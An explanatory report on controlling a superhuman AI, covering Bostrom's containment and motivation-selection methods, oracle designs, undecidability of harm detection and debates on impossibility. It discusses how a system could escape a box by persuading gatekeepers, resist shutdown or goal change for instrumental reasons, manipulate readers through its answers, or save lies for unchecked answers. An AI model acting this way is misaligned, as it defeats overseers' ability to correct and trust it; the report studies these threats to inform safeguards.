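# Controlling and using an AI far more intelligent than humans, and what changes when there are many

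## What it means to control something more intelligent than you

The AI control problem is the question of how people could direct, limit or safely use an artificial intelligence far more capable than they are. The best-known treatment is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. For years after it was published, the problem interested mainly philosophers and a few computer scientists. By November 2026, a board member of the foundation behind OpenAI was discussing it as a problem that might arise within a year.

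"Control" can mean several things. Containment limits what a system receives, sends out and acts on. Oversight means judging a system's work or conduct and correcting it, and the overseer can be a person or a trusted machine. Harnessing means getting useful work out of a system without fully trusting it. A developer can also try to build an aligned system, one whose aims match the intended ones, which would need less of the other three. All of this gets harder as the capability gap grows, that is, as the overseen system becomes more able than its overseer. The gap between a laboratory head and her best chemist is small and limited to one field.

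### What counts as vastly superhuman

In a 1997 draft of *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, published in 1998, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as a mind that far outdoes the most gifted people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Social skills matter as much as scientific ability here, because an AI could get past a human overseer by persuasion. Under this definition, a superintelligence could be one computer or many connected ones.

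Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on work that splits into parallel parts, and adding members or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do things that no other animal can.

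Each form is hard to oversee for a different reason. A system that thinks a thousand times faster than a human gets about six weeks of thinking done during a one-hour committee meeting, so people who could follow every step may never have the time. A collective can take more actions than anyone can review. With a quality superintelligence, the overseer may have plenty of time to read a step and still be unable to tell whether it is right.

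Bostrom thought that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the others. It is less clear how much a collective gains from adding members. The reading-group notes give the example of finding a fact on the internet, where a person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side save only a little time. A commenter on the notes reported that significant advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, based on the commenter's own count from four lists of discoveries. Others answered that earlier scientists had taken the easy problems. The commenter did not publish the count there, so it is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a thousand minds do a thousand times the work of one.

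AI systems in 2026 do not meet the definition, because they are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, says it expects weak AI to have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills". MIRI also argues that machines tend not to stay at the human level for long once they reach it. Its main example is Go, where programs went in about a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, went from no knowledge of the game to better than any human in three days. But Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, and a program can play itself millions of times. Running a company or winning an election doesn't come with exact rules or millions of practice games,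 so Go is better evidence that machine ability has no ceiling at the human level than it is evidence for any particular speed.

### Why the gap matters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, used chess to explain the difficulty in the essay *Belief in Intelligence*. In his example, a weak player watches Garry Kasparov play a grandmaster who is not in the running for world champion. The watcher can predict moves only by looking for the best one, and so would guess the same move in a given position whichever of the two was playing. Yudkowsky argues that believing Kasparov is the better player means putting more probability on final positions that he has won, without having a view about how he will reach them.

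In the essay's second example, a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can confidently predict that you will arrive, even though you can't predict any of the turns. To predict this, you have to believe that your friend wants you to catch the flight, knows the city, and plans well enough to get you there.

An overseer who writes a list of forbidden actions is in the same position as the chess watcher. Anyone able to list every way Kasparov might win would have to be about as good as Kasparov, and a more capable system may likewise find a harmful action that the list's author never thought of. A cautious overseer would therefore permit a few actions and forbid everything else, which is the idea behind containment. Another approach is to rely on the system's motives. In the airport example, a passenger who is sure of the driver's aim doesn't need to approve each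 turn, but this helps only if the passenger is right about the aim.

Chess is a misleading comparison in one respect, because both sides start with the same pieces. Strong players have often removed one of their own pieces, sometimes the queen, when playing weaker opponents, and with a big enough handicap the weaker player wins despite a big difference in skill. Whether people would have that kind of advantage over a superintelligence is a separate question from how intelligent it is.

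### When the weaker party is in charge

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists who doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea, propose treating AI like electricity or the internet, as a transformative technology that people still run. They emphasise the difference between capability and power, and split intelligence into the two in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of human jobs to consist of working with AI and controlling it.

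There are precedents for this kind of control. Business owners who cannot read code employ programmers, and in the 1940s governments relied on physicists to build atomic bombs, though no minister could have checked their work. Economists call such cases principal–agent problems, in which a principal, such as an employer, depends on an agent who knows more and may want something else. According to *Superintelligence 13*, from the same reading group, Bostrom described two of these problems, the familiar one between a sponsor and an employee and a new one between a developer and an AI.

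In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected that the fear of automated systems seizing control does not fit the large economic literature on agents who fail their principals. Economists measure the principal's losses from such failures as "agency rents", and these are normally losses the principal can live with. Hanson also holds that a population of AIs would keep the peace through the institutions that people already use among themselves. He says people trust their neighbours because of those institutions, without being confident that the neighbours share their values.

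*And the AI would have got away with it too if*, a reply to Hanson, accepts the economics but questions its assumptions. Agents do betray their principals "when they can get away with it", and the losses stay modest because courts, auditors or rivals catch them. One contributor to a discussion of the same literature, *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, said that a principal who could watch the agent perfectly would write a contract that punishes every lapse. The physicists of the 1940s worked under guard, but they also had families and salaries, no special gift for politics, and no more hours in the day than the people watching them.

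The central question is how much of that carries over to a superintelligence. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, reviewed the economics and concluded that little of it transfers easily, partly because the models rarely consider agents more intelligent than their principals. They also found the models brittle. Hanson's case is therefore strongest while the intelligence gap is small and existing institutions can still detect cheating, and weakest when AI is far more intelligent than humans. This doesn't prove that control would fail at that point, but the reassuring record comes from smaller gaps.

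Two other papers use the comparison more practically. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield liken the alignment problem to the problem of incomplete contracts. Nearly all contracts leave some situations uncovered, and between people, custom and judges fill the gaps. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends the comparison to AI systems that delegate work to other AI systems. One system's hidden information and differing goals can work against another system, and ultimately against the person who set the task.

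### Limiting what a system can do, or shaping what it aims at

Bostrom sorted the possible answers into two families. Capability control restricts what the system can do. *Superintelligence 13* describes four main ways of going about it:

- Boxing cuts down the system's contact with the outside world, though it has to have some contact to be of any use.
- Incentive methods arrange matters so that cooperation pays, for instance through penalties or through rewards that shrink so fast with time that a long plot isn't worth the risk of detection.
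- Stunting holds back the system's abilities or information. Too little stunting leaves it dangerous and too much leaves it useless, and a strong system may infer a great deal from scraps.
- Tripwires are tests that the system doesn't know about, with a shutdown if it crosses a line.

Motivation selection tries to shape the system's aims. The EA Forum's topic entry *Motivation selection method* lists four versions. Direct specification means writing out the aims or rules. Domesticity means giving the system only modest ambitions. Indirect normativity means giving it a procedure for working out what it ought to value. Augmentation means starting with a mind whose motives are already decent and making it more intelligent.

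Oversight belongs to both families. An overseer can stop a bad action before it takes effect, and developers can train the system on the overseer's verdicts to change what it aims at.

According to the reading-group notes, capability control has the weakness that a boxed or stunted system does less than it could, so someone else's unrestricted system may overtake it. But a restricted system might still be useful enough to help people reach a safer position, according to the same notes, and that is the hope behind harnessing. The philosopher John Danaher, in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), explained Bostrom's view that either family of control methods has to be in place before the system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards the system may hold a decisive advantage and nobody may be able to impose anything on it.

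### Why a system might resist a shutdown

That warning assumes that the system would object. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) explains why it might. A system whose only aim is to compute digits of pi will compute more of them if it is still running tomorrow, so it has a reason to keep running even if it does not fear death. It will also compute more if it still has that aim tomorrow, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from changing the aim. The same reasoning applies to aims involving paperclips or grains of sand, and to almost any aim that extends into the future. Bostrom calls such reasons instrumentally convergent, because many different ends lead to the same means. He also argues that high intelligence can be combined with more or less any final aim, so we cannot assume that an intelligent system will be kind. The system will cooperate with people only as long as it expects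 cooperation to serve its aim best, so its good behavior under supervision is weak evidence of how it will behave unsupervised.

A program can copy itself, so its aims may not depend on any one running process surviving. Switching off a single machine might achieve nothing if another copy is still pursuing those aims elsewhere.

Not everyone finds the argument persuasive. The science writer Brian Clegg, reviewing Bostrom's book, thought it gave too little attention to simply pulling the plug, by shutting down the power station if necessary. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, expected engineers to reprogram any AI whose decisions they disliked. Both remedies depend on people noticing the trouble in time and on the system not having prepared for such a predictable move. The argument also has limits. It describes a reason that a planning system would have, but whether trained AI systems have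 long-range goals is a question for experiments. Bostrom acknowledged that other superintelligent agents complicate the reasoning in ways that nobody yet fully understood.

### Where matters stood in late 2026

How soon any of this becomes practical depends on how fast AI improves, and in the autumn of 2026 several people shortened their forecasts. Two developments account for much of the shift, both described in *OpenAI Foundation Director Proposes a Pause in Development*, a Japanese report carried by HeadTopics (2026). The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of research results in mathematics in about a month. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had also estimated from internal data at Anthropic that performance on clearly gradable tasks was improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. Outsiders cannot check this figure because METR could not publish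 some of the underlying data. Both developments concern work that is easy to mark, so they are weaker evidence of progress in judgement or politics.

The forecast that drew the most attention came from Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human ratings and had run safety work for the US government's AI institute. Speaking as a private citizen in a mid-November interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within one year at "maybe" one in three if development did not slow. He put the chance of AI systems taking over within that year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers pressed ahead without precautions. According to Patel's summary, he also thought no single current approach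 had a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

He describes these systems as ones that humans would have very little chance of controlling. The one-in-three figure is therefore partly a forecast about control, and someone more optimistic about the available control methods could accept what he says about speed but reject the rest.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expected slower progress. Later that month, Patel (2026) brought him together with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They disagreed about the likelihood of a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research on a fixed stock of computing power, the better systems improve it further, and the process continues through many orders of magnitude. Erdil thought the evidence was too thin for high confidence and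 gave this a 10–20% chance over three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, took a position between them. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a system that could fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worried that some readers had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. These forecasts cover different events over different periods, and they rest on a few people's judgement about a process with no close precedent. Even Erdil's lower figure is high for an event this consequential, and he and Kokotajlo agreed that it called for a plan.

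This report starts with a single system, where the methods are easiest to examine. It first covers containment, including an argument from computability theory that no general procedure can guarantee it, and then narrow questions whose answers people or machines can check, as a computer can check a formal proof. Next it covers harder cases, in which humans cannot judge an answer alone, the gap in intelligence keeps widening, or safety depends on the system's aims. The later sections cover thousands of copies of one system, systems that check one another and might collude, and finally rival systems with different owners. The discussion of rival systems includes the case for not building them at all.

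## Containing a superhuman system

Containment means restricting what a system can do, whatever its motives, because it might be hostile. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) defined the task for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle most of the mental work people do. Developers have to prevent the system from tampering with its surroundings without permission. They also have to protect the integrity of what they observe during testing, because they can't rely on results the system can alter.

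*Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, is an early analysis that later writers still cite. They found that even an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, is hard to control, although it looks like the easiest case. Armstrong covered the same material in a shorter paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. Developers can limit the machine's physical surroundings, the information it receives, the answers it gives, and the people who read them.

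### Physical access

Engineers understand physical limits better than any other kind. Developers can put the machine in a shielded room, deny it limbs and any control over moving parts, and bury the room in concrete. Armstrong also suggests explosives that a human guard could set off. He prefers "dumb" barriers to sophisticated ones, because a very capable system might defeat an electronic lock but can't break down a wall without limbs.

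He thinks a well-designed box would leave persuasion as the system's only way out, and he counts removing any chance of building things as a definite achievement. The box would do little to reduce the usefulness of a system that answers questions in text. It would do much more to limit a system that people want to run a laboratory, manage a supply chain or work on other computers, because it removes the access those tasks require. Once developers allow some access to make a system useful, they have to trust software barriers, and these have failed against weaker systems, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when its agents got out of a test environment.

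Yudkowsky objected in *Dreams of Friendliness* that firm walls work much better for boiling kettles than for minds faster and smarter than one's own. Steam pushes equally on every part of a kettle, while an intelligent system can look for the weak point. This is a good reason not to rely on containment alone, but a weaker reason to go without it, because a system that can act only by persuading someone has fewer options than one that can also act directly.

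### What goes in

Limiting a system's inputs could make it harder for the system to manipulate its keepers, because it would know less about them. Armstrong ranks this last among the limits on information that he considers. Every question reveals something about whoever asks it. A request for a cheaper alloy, for example, reveals which metals people have, what they can afford and roughly how advanced their industry is.

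He explains the difficulty through Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. No algorithm can compute this length in general, so people cannot calculate how much information a question reveals. A superintelligence would estimate it better than they could, and people might reveal a great deal without ever finding out.

Armstrong rates wiping the system's memory after each run more highly, which prevents some kinds of long-term planning. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) includes a similar measure, which stops a system from building up information about its researchers from one run to the next. Armstrong ranks a third method below memory wiping but above the first. This method runs the system inside several layers of simulated computers so that the system can't be sure which layer is real. He expects this to help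 most when a highly technical system is asked highly technical questions.

All three measures limit a system's usefulness more as its work gets broader. A system can look for a proof of a theorem without knowing anything about people or remembering the theorems it worked on before. To advise a government on an epidemic, it needs to know how people behave and remember what it recommended last month.

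### The people who read the answers

Someone eventually has to read what the system produces, and *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* treats that reader as the most dangerous weakness in its containment. The evidence usually cited is a set of role-plays in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and another person played the gatekeeper, who would receive $10 for keeping him in. Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out in three of five attempts.

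We can learn little from five informal games about how often gatekeepers would give in, and a gatekeeper who stood to lose $10 had less reason to hold firm than one who feared a catastrophe. But Yudkowsky had only human abilities. Armstrong asks readers to imagine a committee of extremely clever and convincing people who work together perfectly and at great speed. Such a system could promise an end to hunger, war and disease, so a kind gatekeeper would be no safer than a greedy one. It could also exploit rivalries between the people in charge.

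Limiting how many people read an oracle's answers reduces the risk of persuasion but leaves other risks. Without ever lying, the oracle could become so important to the economy that nobody would dare turn it off, whatever it did. Its designs might also contain flaws that no reader can detect. Patients who take a drug it designed are exposed to its choices even if they never read its answers. Keeping the answers from everyone who could act on them would remove these risks, but it would also make the oracle useless.

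### Counting the possible answers

Developers can weaken the system's influence over readers by limiting how much it may say. A system that may send k bits chooses among 2^k possible messages. If k is small, people can go through every message in advance, decide how they would respond to each, and check that none of those responses would be disastrous. Avoiding disaster then doesn't depend on which message the system picks or why.

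The number of possible messages grows too fast for this to work for long. The table assumes that people need one hour to prepare for each possible message and that a working year has 2,000 hours.

| What the system may send | Possible messages | Preparation at one hour each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes-or-no answer | 2 | 2 hours |
| 5 yes-or-no answers | 32 | 32 hours |
| 10 yes-or-no answers | 1,024 | about half a working year |
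| 20 yes-or-no answers | 1,048,576 | about 524 working years |

A page of 2,000 characters is far beyond this. Even if each character carried only one bit, the number of possible pages would have 603 digits. Small relaxations also greatly increase the number of possible outputs. Armstrong suggests permitting the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which allows about 3.5 billion combinations over twenty answers. A probability given to three decimal places can take about a thousand values, so it carries about as much information as ten yes-or-no answers.

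*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) turns the idea into a design called a low-bandwidth oracle. The system picks its answer from a fixed list that excludes anything that could lead to its release. To build the list, developers estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. This estimate is the design's weak point because people must guess how much a superintelligence could achieve with a few words.

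Limits on message length can also fail when developers combine several messages. Suppose they trust any message of up to 5 bits but need 10 bits to choose among 1,024 possibilities. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half is one of 32 messages that people consider safe, but nobody has vetted the 1,024 combinations. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this arrangement safe only if people can check and settle the first answer before they ask for the second.

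An oracle that answers many questions and cares about the long run could send a series of answers that are harmless one by one but dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require a system that cares only about the reward for its next answer. Limiting a system to narrow outputs protects people regardless of its motives if they use it once, but with regular use the protection depends on an assumption about what the system wants.

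Narrow answers also shift work onto the people asking. Five bits are enough to identify the best of 32 candidate drugs, but somebody has to find the 32 candidates first. A short answer can still be false. People might ask whether a dam will hold and plan to fill the reservoir if the system answers "yes". That answer is only one bit, but their plan doesn't prepare them for it being a lie.

### The price of a tight box

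*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* uses the term heavy containment for a box that developers have strong theoretical reasons to think nothing can get around. Earlier researchers mostly assumed the contained system would be superintelligent, so they aimed for this standard, which greatly reduces computing performance and what the system can do. Light containment sacrifices less of both and suits less powerful systems. For example, research groups that have not yet built an AGI can use it to guard against one escaping before they notice they have built it. According to the guidelines, light containment is unlikely to be enough for a superintelligence.

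Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy wrote that the containment measures proposed up to 2016 seemed too burdensome for a competitive AGI project to adopt. They wanted researchers to develop lighter tools early, so that teams could build them into their normal work and test them before they had to work perfectly the first time.

Containment has an advantage that helps make up for these drawbacks, because people can agree on what success would look like. Armstrong imagines libertarians, communists, religious groups and environmentalists each trying to build a safe AI that acts on its own. Each group would want to give it different values. If they set out to build a safe oracle instead, they would all want a system that stays in its box and answers accurately.

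### Can a program detect danger in any other program?

Suppose the box works perfectly, and experts test the system inside it and let it out only if it is harmless. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) concludes that no procedure could reliably decide whether the system is harmless. This conclusion rests on a result that Alan Turing published in the 1930s.

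Turing considered the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. No program can do this correctly for every program and input. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses it to predict the second program's own behavior and then does the opposite. The second program would loop forever if the prediction were "stops" and stop if the prediction were "runs forever". The prediction would be wrong either way, so the first program cannot exist.

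Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect detector of harm would also be a perfect predictor of halting:

1. Suppose there is a program, Harm, that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running them would harm people.
2. Choose any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, runs a routine that is certain to harm people.
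3. Running T is harmless in itself, because it is a computation cut off from the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if and only if T stops.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. If the answer is "harmful", T stops, and if the answer is "harmless", T runs forever.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since no program can do that, Harm cannot exist.

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice had published a more general result in 1953, covering every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which uses the same construction with any such property in place of harm.

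Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can imitate any program and that its input, the state of the world, can be arbitrarily complex. Deciding whether the machine is safe would then require deciding whether arbitrary programs are safe, so they conclude that no algorithm solves the containment problem in general.

### What the proof leaves open

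The theorem concerns a procedure for judging whether programs are harmful, and has little bearing on isolation. Alfonseca and colleagues define a containable machine as one with a control strategy that blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. Blocking everything would be safe and easy to compute, but it would also block harmless actions, which the definition rules out. Step 3 of the proof even assumes that a computation cut off from the world harms nobody.

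The result also concerns all programs at once, so it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. This is the main objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge institute. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers have proved that particular operating systems do what their designers specified, partly by writing the code in a way that makes proofs easier.

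Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this. Formal verification, or proving that software is correct, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for train scheduling. They argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change cannot be restricted this way. CSER replied that developers could build even a very capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people care about aren't arbitrary either. Coding agents weaken that reply, because their job is to write and run new programs. Developers could still restrict the programming language an agent uses.

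Programmers already do something similar. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026), a physics paper that borrows from computer science, describes how compilers use type systems, rules about how the parts of a program may fit together. These rules forbid some good programs, but they let the compiler guarantee certain properties of every program it accepts.

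A test may also decline to answer. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), on the governance of autonomous software, states the constraint as a choice among three virtues that no analysis of arbitrary programs can combine:

- Soundness means never approving a program that breaks the rule.
- Completeness means never rejecting a program that keeps it.
- Decidability means always finishing with an answer.

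A cautious overseer can accept a checker that rejects some safe programs. The program HaltHarm, which is used to show that a perfect detector is impossible, runs another program, T, and then a harmful routine. A crude checker that rejects anything containing a harmful routine would reject HaltHarm immediately. This is a mistake if T runs forever, because the harmful routine would never start, but the mistake only sacrifices some usefulness and kills no one. The checker can also answer "unsure", as long as overseers treat that as a rejection.

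The 2016 preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues called containment impossible in principle, but the version published in 2021 claims this only of "total containment". It adds that approximate methods exist for other problems of this kind, so in the best case people would face an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Most engineers would accept such a rate for an ordinary program, but it is less reassuring for a superintelligence, which might look for the cases that the test gets wrong.

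Alfonseca and colleagues also tried to show that the difficulty is practical, using busy beavers, which are tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general method can identify them. When the article appeared, mathematicians had identified them only for machines with up to four internal states, and about 40 five-state machines remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. People can thus answer an undecidable question case by case, but the effort grows without limit as the cases get larger.

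A proof of safety for a superintelligence is still unlikely. Somebody would have to define "harm" precisely and describe the world in which it might happen. Today's leading systems also consist of billions of learned numbers that nobody wrote with proof in mind. CSER acknowledged that such programs may be unpredictable in practice and called this a great potential source of risk. These obstacles are serious, but they are engineering problems, and the halting problem adds little to them.

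### Yampolskiy's claim that control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who helped write *The AGI Containment Problem*, makes the much broader claim in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the control problem has no solution. He thinks we can at best make AI *safer*, never 100% safe, which he considers insufficient when the danger is extinction. He regards capability control, including containment, as a temporary measure at best.

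He also puts the burden of proof on those who think control is possible. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and he knew of no proof or rigorous argument that this one is. He focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, but accepts that people can verify and fully control a simple program such as one that plays tic-tac-toe.

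*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, breaks an argument that Yampolskiy made in a podcast interview into premises. He compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that guaranteeing it would require writing the most complex software ever with no bugs, then keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more while the system learns, changes itself and meets malicious people. Formal verification can approach certainty but not reach it. People can recover from an ordinary computer security breach and try again, but they could not recover from extinction.

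The comparison with perpetual motion is too strong. Physicists reject perpetual motion machines because the laws of thermodynamics rule out every possible design. No comparable law covers the control of AI, and the computability results rule out only a universal, error-free test. The demand for zero bugs is also too strict, because most bugs are not catastrophic and developers can combine safeguards so that one catches what another misses.

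Yudkowsky, who is himself pessimistic about AI, had raised a related objection years before, and Yampolskiy quotes it at length. He argued that calling safe AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every possible design for a mind, so a single counterexample would refute it. He thought it more likely that the problem is solvable but that nobody will solve it in time. He also distinguished a mathematical proof of impossibility from the feeling of not seeing any way to do something, and said that by "impossible" he had only ever meant the feeling.

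Yampolskiy's argument about duration is stronger. If there is a 1% chance each year of a failure that nobody can undo, the chance of getting through a century without one is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With a yearly risk of 0.1% it is about 90%, and with 0.01% it is 99%. Under any constant risk, failure eventually becomes nearly certain. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2%. The disagreement is largely about whether the risk falls as people learn or rises as the systems improve. Yampolskiy's premises suggest that it rises, and he is probably right if developers keep increasing the capability gap while their safeguards stay the same.

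Tamlyn Hunt, a philosophy and neuroscience scholar, built on this work in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. He argued that a superintelligence would exploit any hole, however small, so imperfect solutions only encourage developers to carry on, and he called for a pause. Jan Leike, who then led safety work at OpenAI, told him that nothing in the real world is perfect, that solutions are either good enough or not, and that the bar depends on how the technology develops. Yampolskiy was milder than Hunt, and thought safety research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%, which could still be better than nothing. He gave no calculation for either figure, and the 2% is a very pessimistic forecast rather than a proof.

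## Narrow questions and answers that can be checked

Developers who cannot prove that a system is safe may still get useful work from it if they ask only for things whose value doesn't depend on trusting it. How much they can get this way depends on how much the system does on its own and whether people can tell good results from bad ones.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Bostrom's 2014 book describes three roles that a superintelligence could fill. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out one command, then waits for the next. A sovereign has a broad and lasting mandate, which it pursues without waiting for orders.

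Suppose a government wants to end malaria. An oracle could describe a vaccine, and people would then read the design, test it and manufacture it. A genie could run the laboratories, order the supplies and report back when malaria was gone. A sovereign with a mandate to improve health would decide for itself to end malaria, then move on to the next disease. The genie saves people the work of carrying out the plan, and the sovereign also saves them the work of deciding what to do next. But when people hand over this work, they lose chances to object. They choose a genie's goal but not its means, and they choose only a sovereign's mandate, so a mistake in the mandate could last indefinitely.

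These roles overlap in practice. Bostrom suggested a genie that predicts the results of a command and asks for confirmation before it starts, and noted that a sovereign could do the same. An owner who feeds an oracle's answers straight into an automated laboratory has turned the oracle into a genie. Today's coding agents are closest to genies, because they take an instruction, act on it with software tools and stop.

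*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* calls genies and sovereigns obviously dangerous, and warns that owners could use even an oracle destructively. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, sought safety in specialised problem-solvers that finish a task by delivering an answer, such as a superhuman theorem prover that has never learned anything about language or politics.

### Rewarding an oracle for the right thing

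An oracle's incentives depend on how its designers reward it. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case, in which the oracle has unlimited intelligence, values release above everything else, and has at least one possible message that would lead people to release it. Their low-bandwidth oracle can't send that message because it can only choose from a short list of vetted answers.

The designers still have to reward the oracle for choosing well. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, people ask it which company's shares will do best over the next week. At the end of the week, they rank the companies and give the oracle a reward of (n − r)/(n − 1), where n is the number of companies and r is the rank of its choice. With 32 companies, the oracle gets 1 for choosing the best, about 0.94 for the third best and 0 for the worst.

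This reward is flawed because people learn the answer before the week ends. If investors buy whatever the oracle names, the oracle can make almost any answer come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. The worst questions are ones where an unlikely outcome becomes likely as soon as the oracle names it, because the oracle is then deciding the outcome.

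Their counterfactual oracle removes this incentive in a different way:

1. People ask for a number that they can measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle gives its answer without knowing whether anyone will read it. With a small probability, a random event called an erasure hides the answer from everyone.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down immediately with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
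4. If there is an erasure, an automatic system stores the answer, waits for the real figure and pays a reward that depends on how close the answer was.

The oracle can be rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. It therefore gains nothing by manipulating readers, and does best by predicting what will happen if the answer stays hidden.

The reward also has to favour honest estimates. One suitable reward is −(F − o)², where F is the true figure and o is the oracle's answer. Suppose the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8. An answer of 6 is always off by 2, so it earns −4. An answer of 8 is right half the time and off by 4 the other half, so it earns −8 on average. The best answer is always the expected value, a property that makes this reward what statisticians call a proper scoring rule. Because the reward counts only after an erasure, the oracle's best answer is the expected value of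 F *given that nobody reads the answer*.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on a toy problem with 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, the companies' profits ranged from 25 down to 0. If people read it, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have made plus 60% of what the oracle had predicted. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6. A small neural network, trained only on predictions that were erased before anyone read them, learned to predict almost perfectly what profits would be when nobody read the prediction. Its error on published predictions never reached zero, because publishing them changed the profits.

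The same formula shows what the design prevents. An oracle rewarded for accurate *published* predictions would announce 10.5 for the company that should have made 6, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The prediction would be accurate because publishing it changed the result. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the remedy by tracing which events can affect the reward. What happens after people read the answer no longer affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to steer those events.

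The design has drawbacks. Someone who asks how many people an epidemic will kill learns how many would die if nobody got the warning. That number is a good reason to act but a poor forecast of the deaths once people do. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tries the treatment after an erasure, so that the automatic system can score the answer. People also can't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might predict this and base its answer on a world in which people read the second one's answer.

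A later design, in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), moves the erasure into the model the system uses for planning, so people never lose an answer. All these designs assume that the system pursues the reward its designers wrote down and that it can't tamper with the scoring.

### Spot checks

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes that people ask only questions they could eventually answer themselves, then thoroughly check a random sample of the answers. They have to choose the sample after the oracle has answered, because an oracle that can work out which questions are tests may answer those differently.

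If people spot-check 1,000 answers and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all the answers are wrong. This is good evidence about routine mistakes but poor protection against a rare lie, since a system that lies once in 10,000 answers has about a 90% chance of passing the test. A hostile system would save its lie for the answer that mattered most. Spot checks also don't cover the questions people most want a superintelligence to answer, which are the ones they couldn't answer themselves in any amount of time.

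### Why checking can be easier than finding

People can check every answer to some problems, including answers they could never have found. For example, multiplying 83 by 97 takes one step on paper and gives 8,051. To recover the two factors from 8,051, a person might try dividing by each prime in turn, and would reach 83 on the 23rd try.

The difference becomes enormous with larger numbers. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, because the school method takes only about 90,000 small multiplications. Finding those primes from their product by trying divisors one by one would mean working through numbers up to about 300 digits long, which no computer could ever complete. Faster methods exist, but when researchers factored a 250-digit number in 2020, they used many machines, and the total computing time was equal to about 2,700 years on a single processor core.

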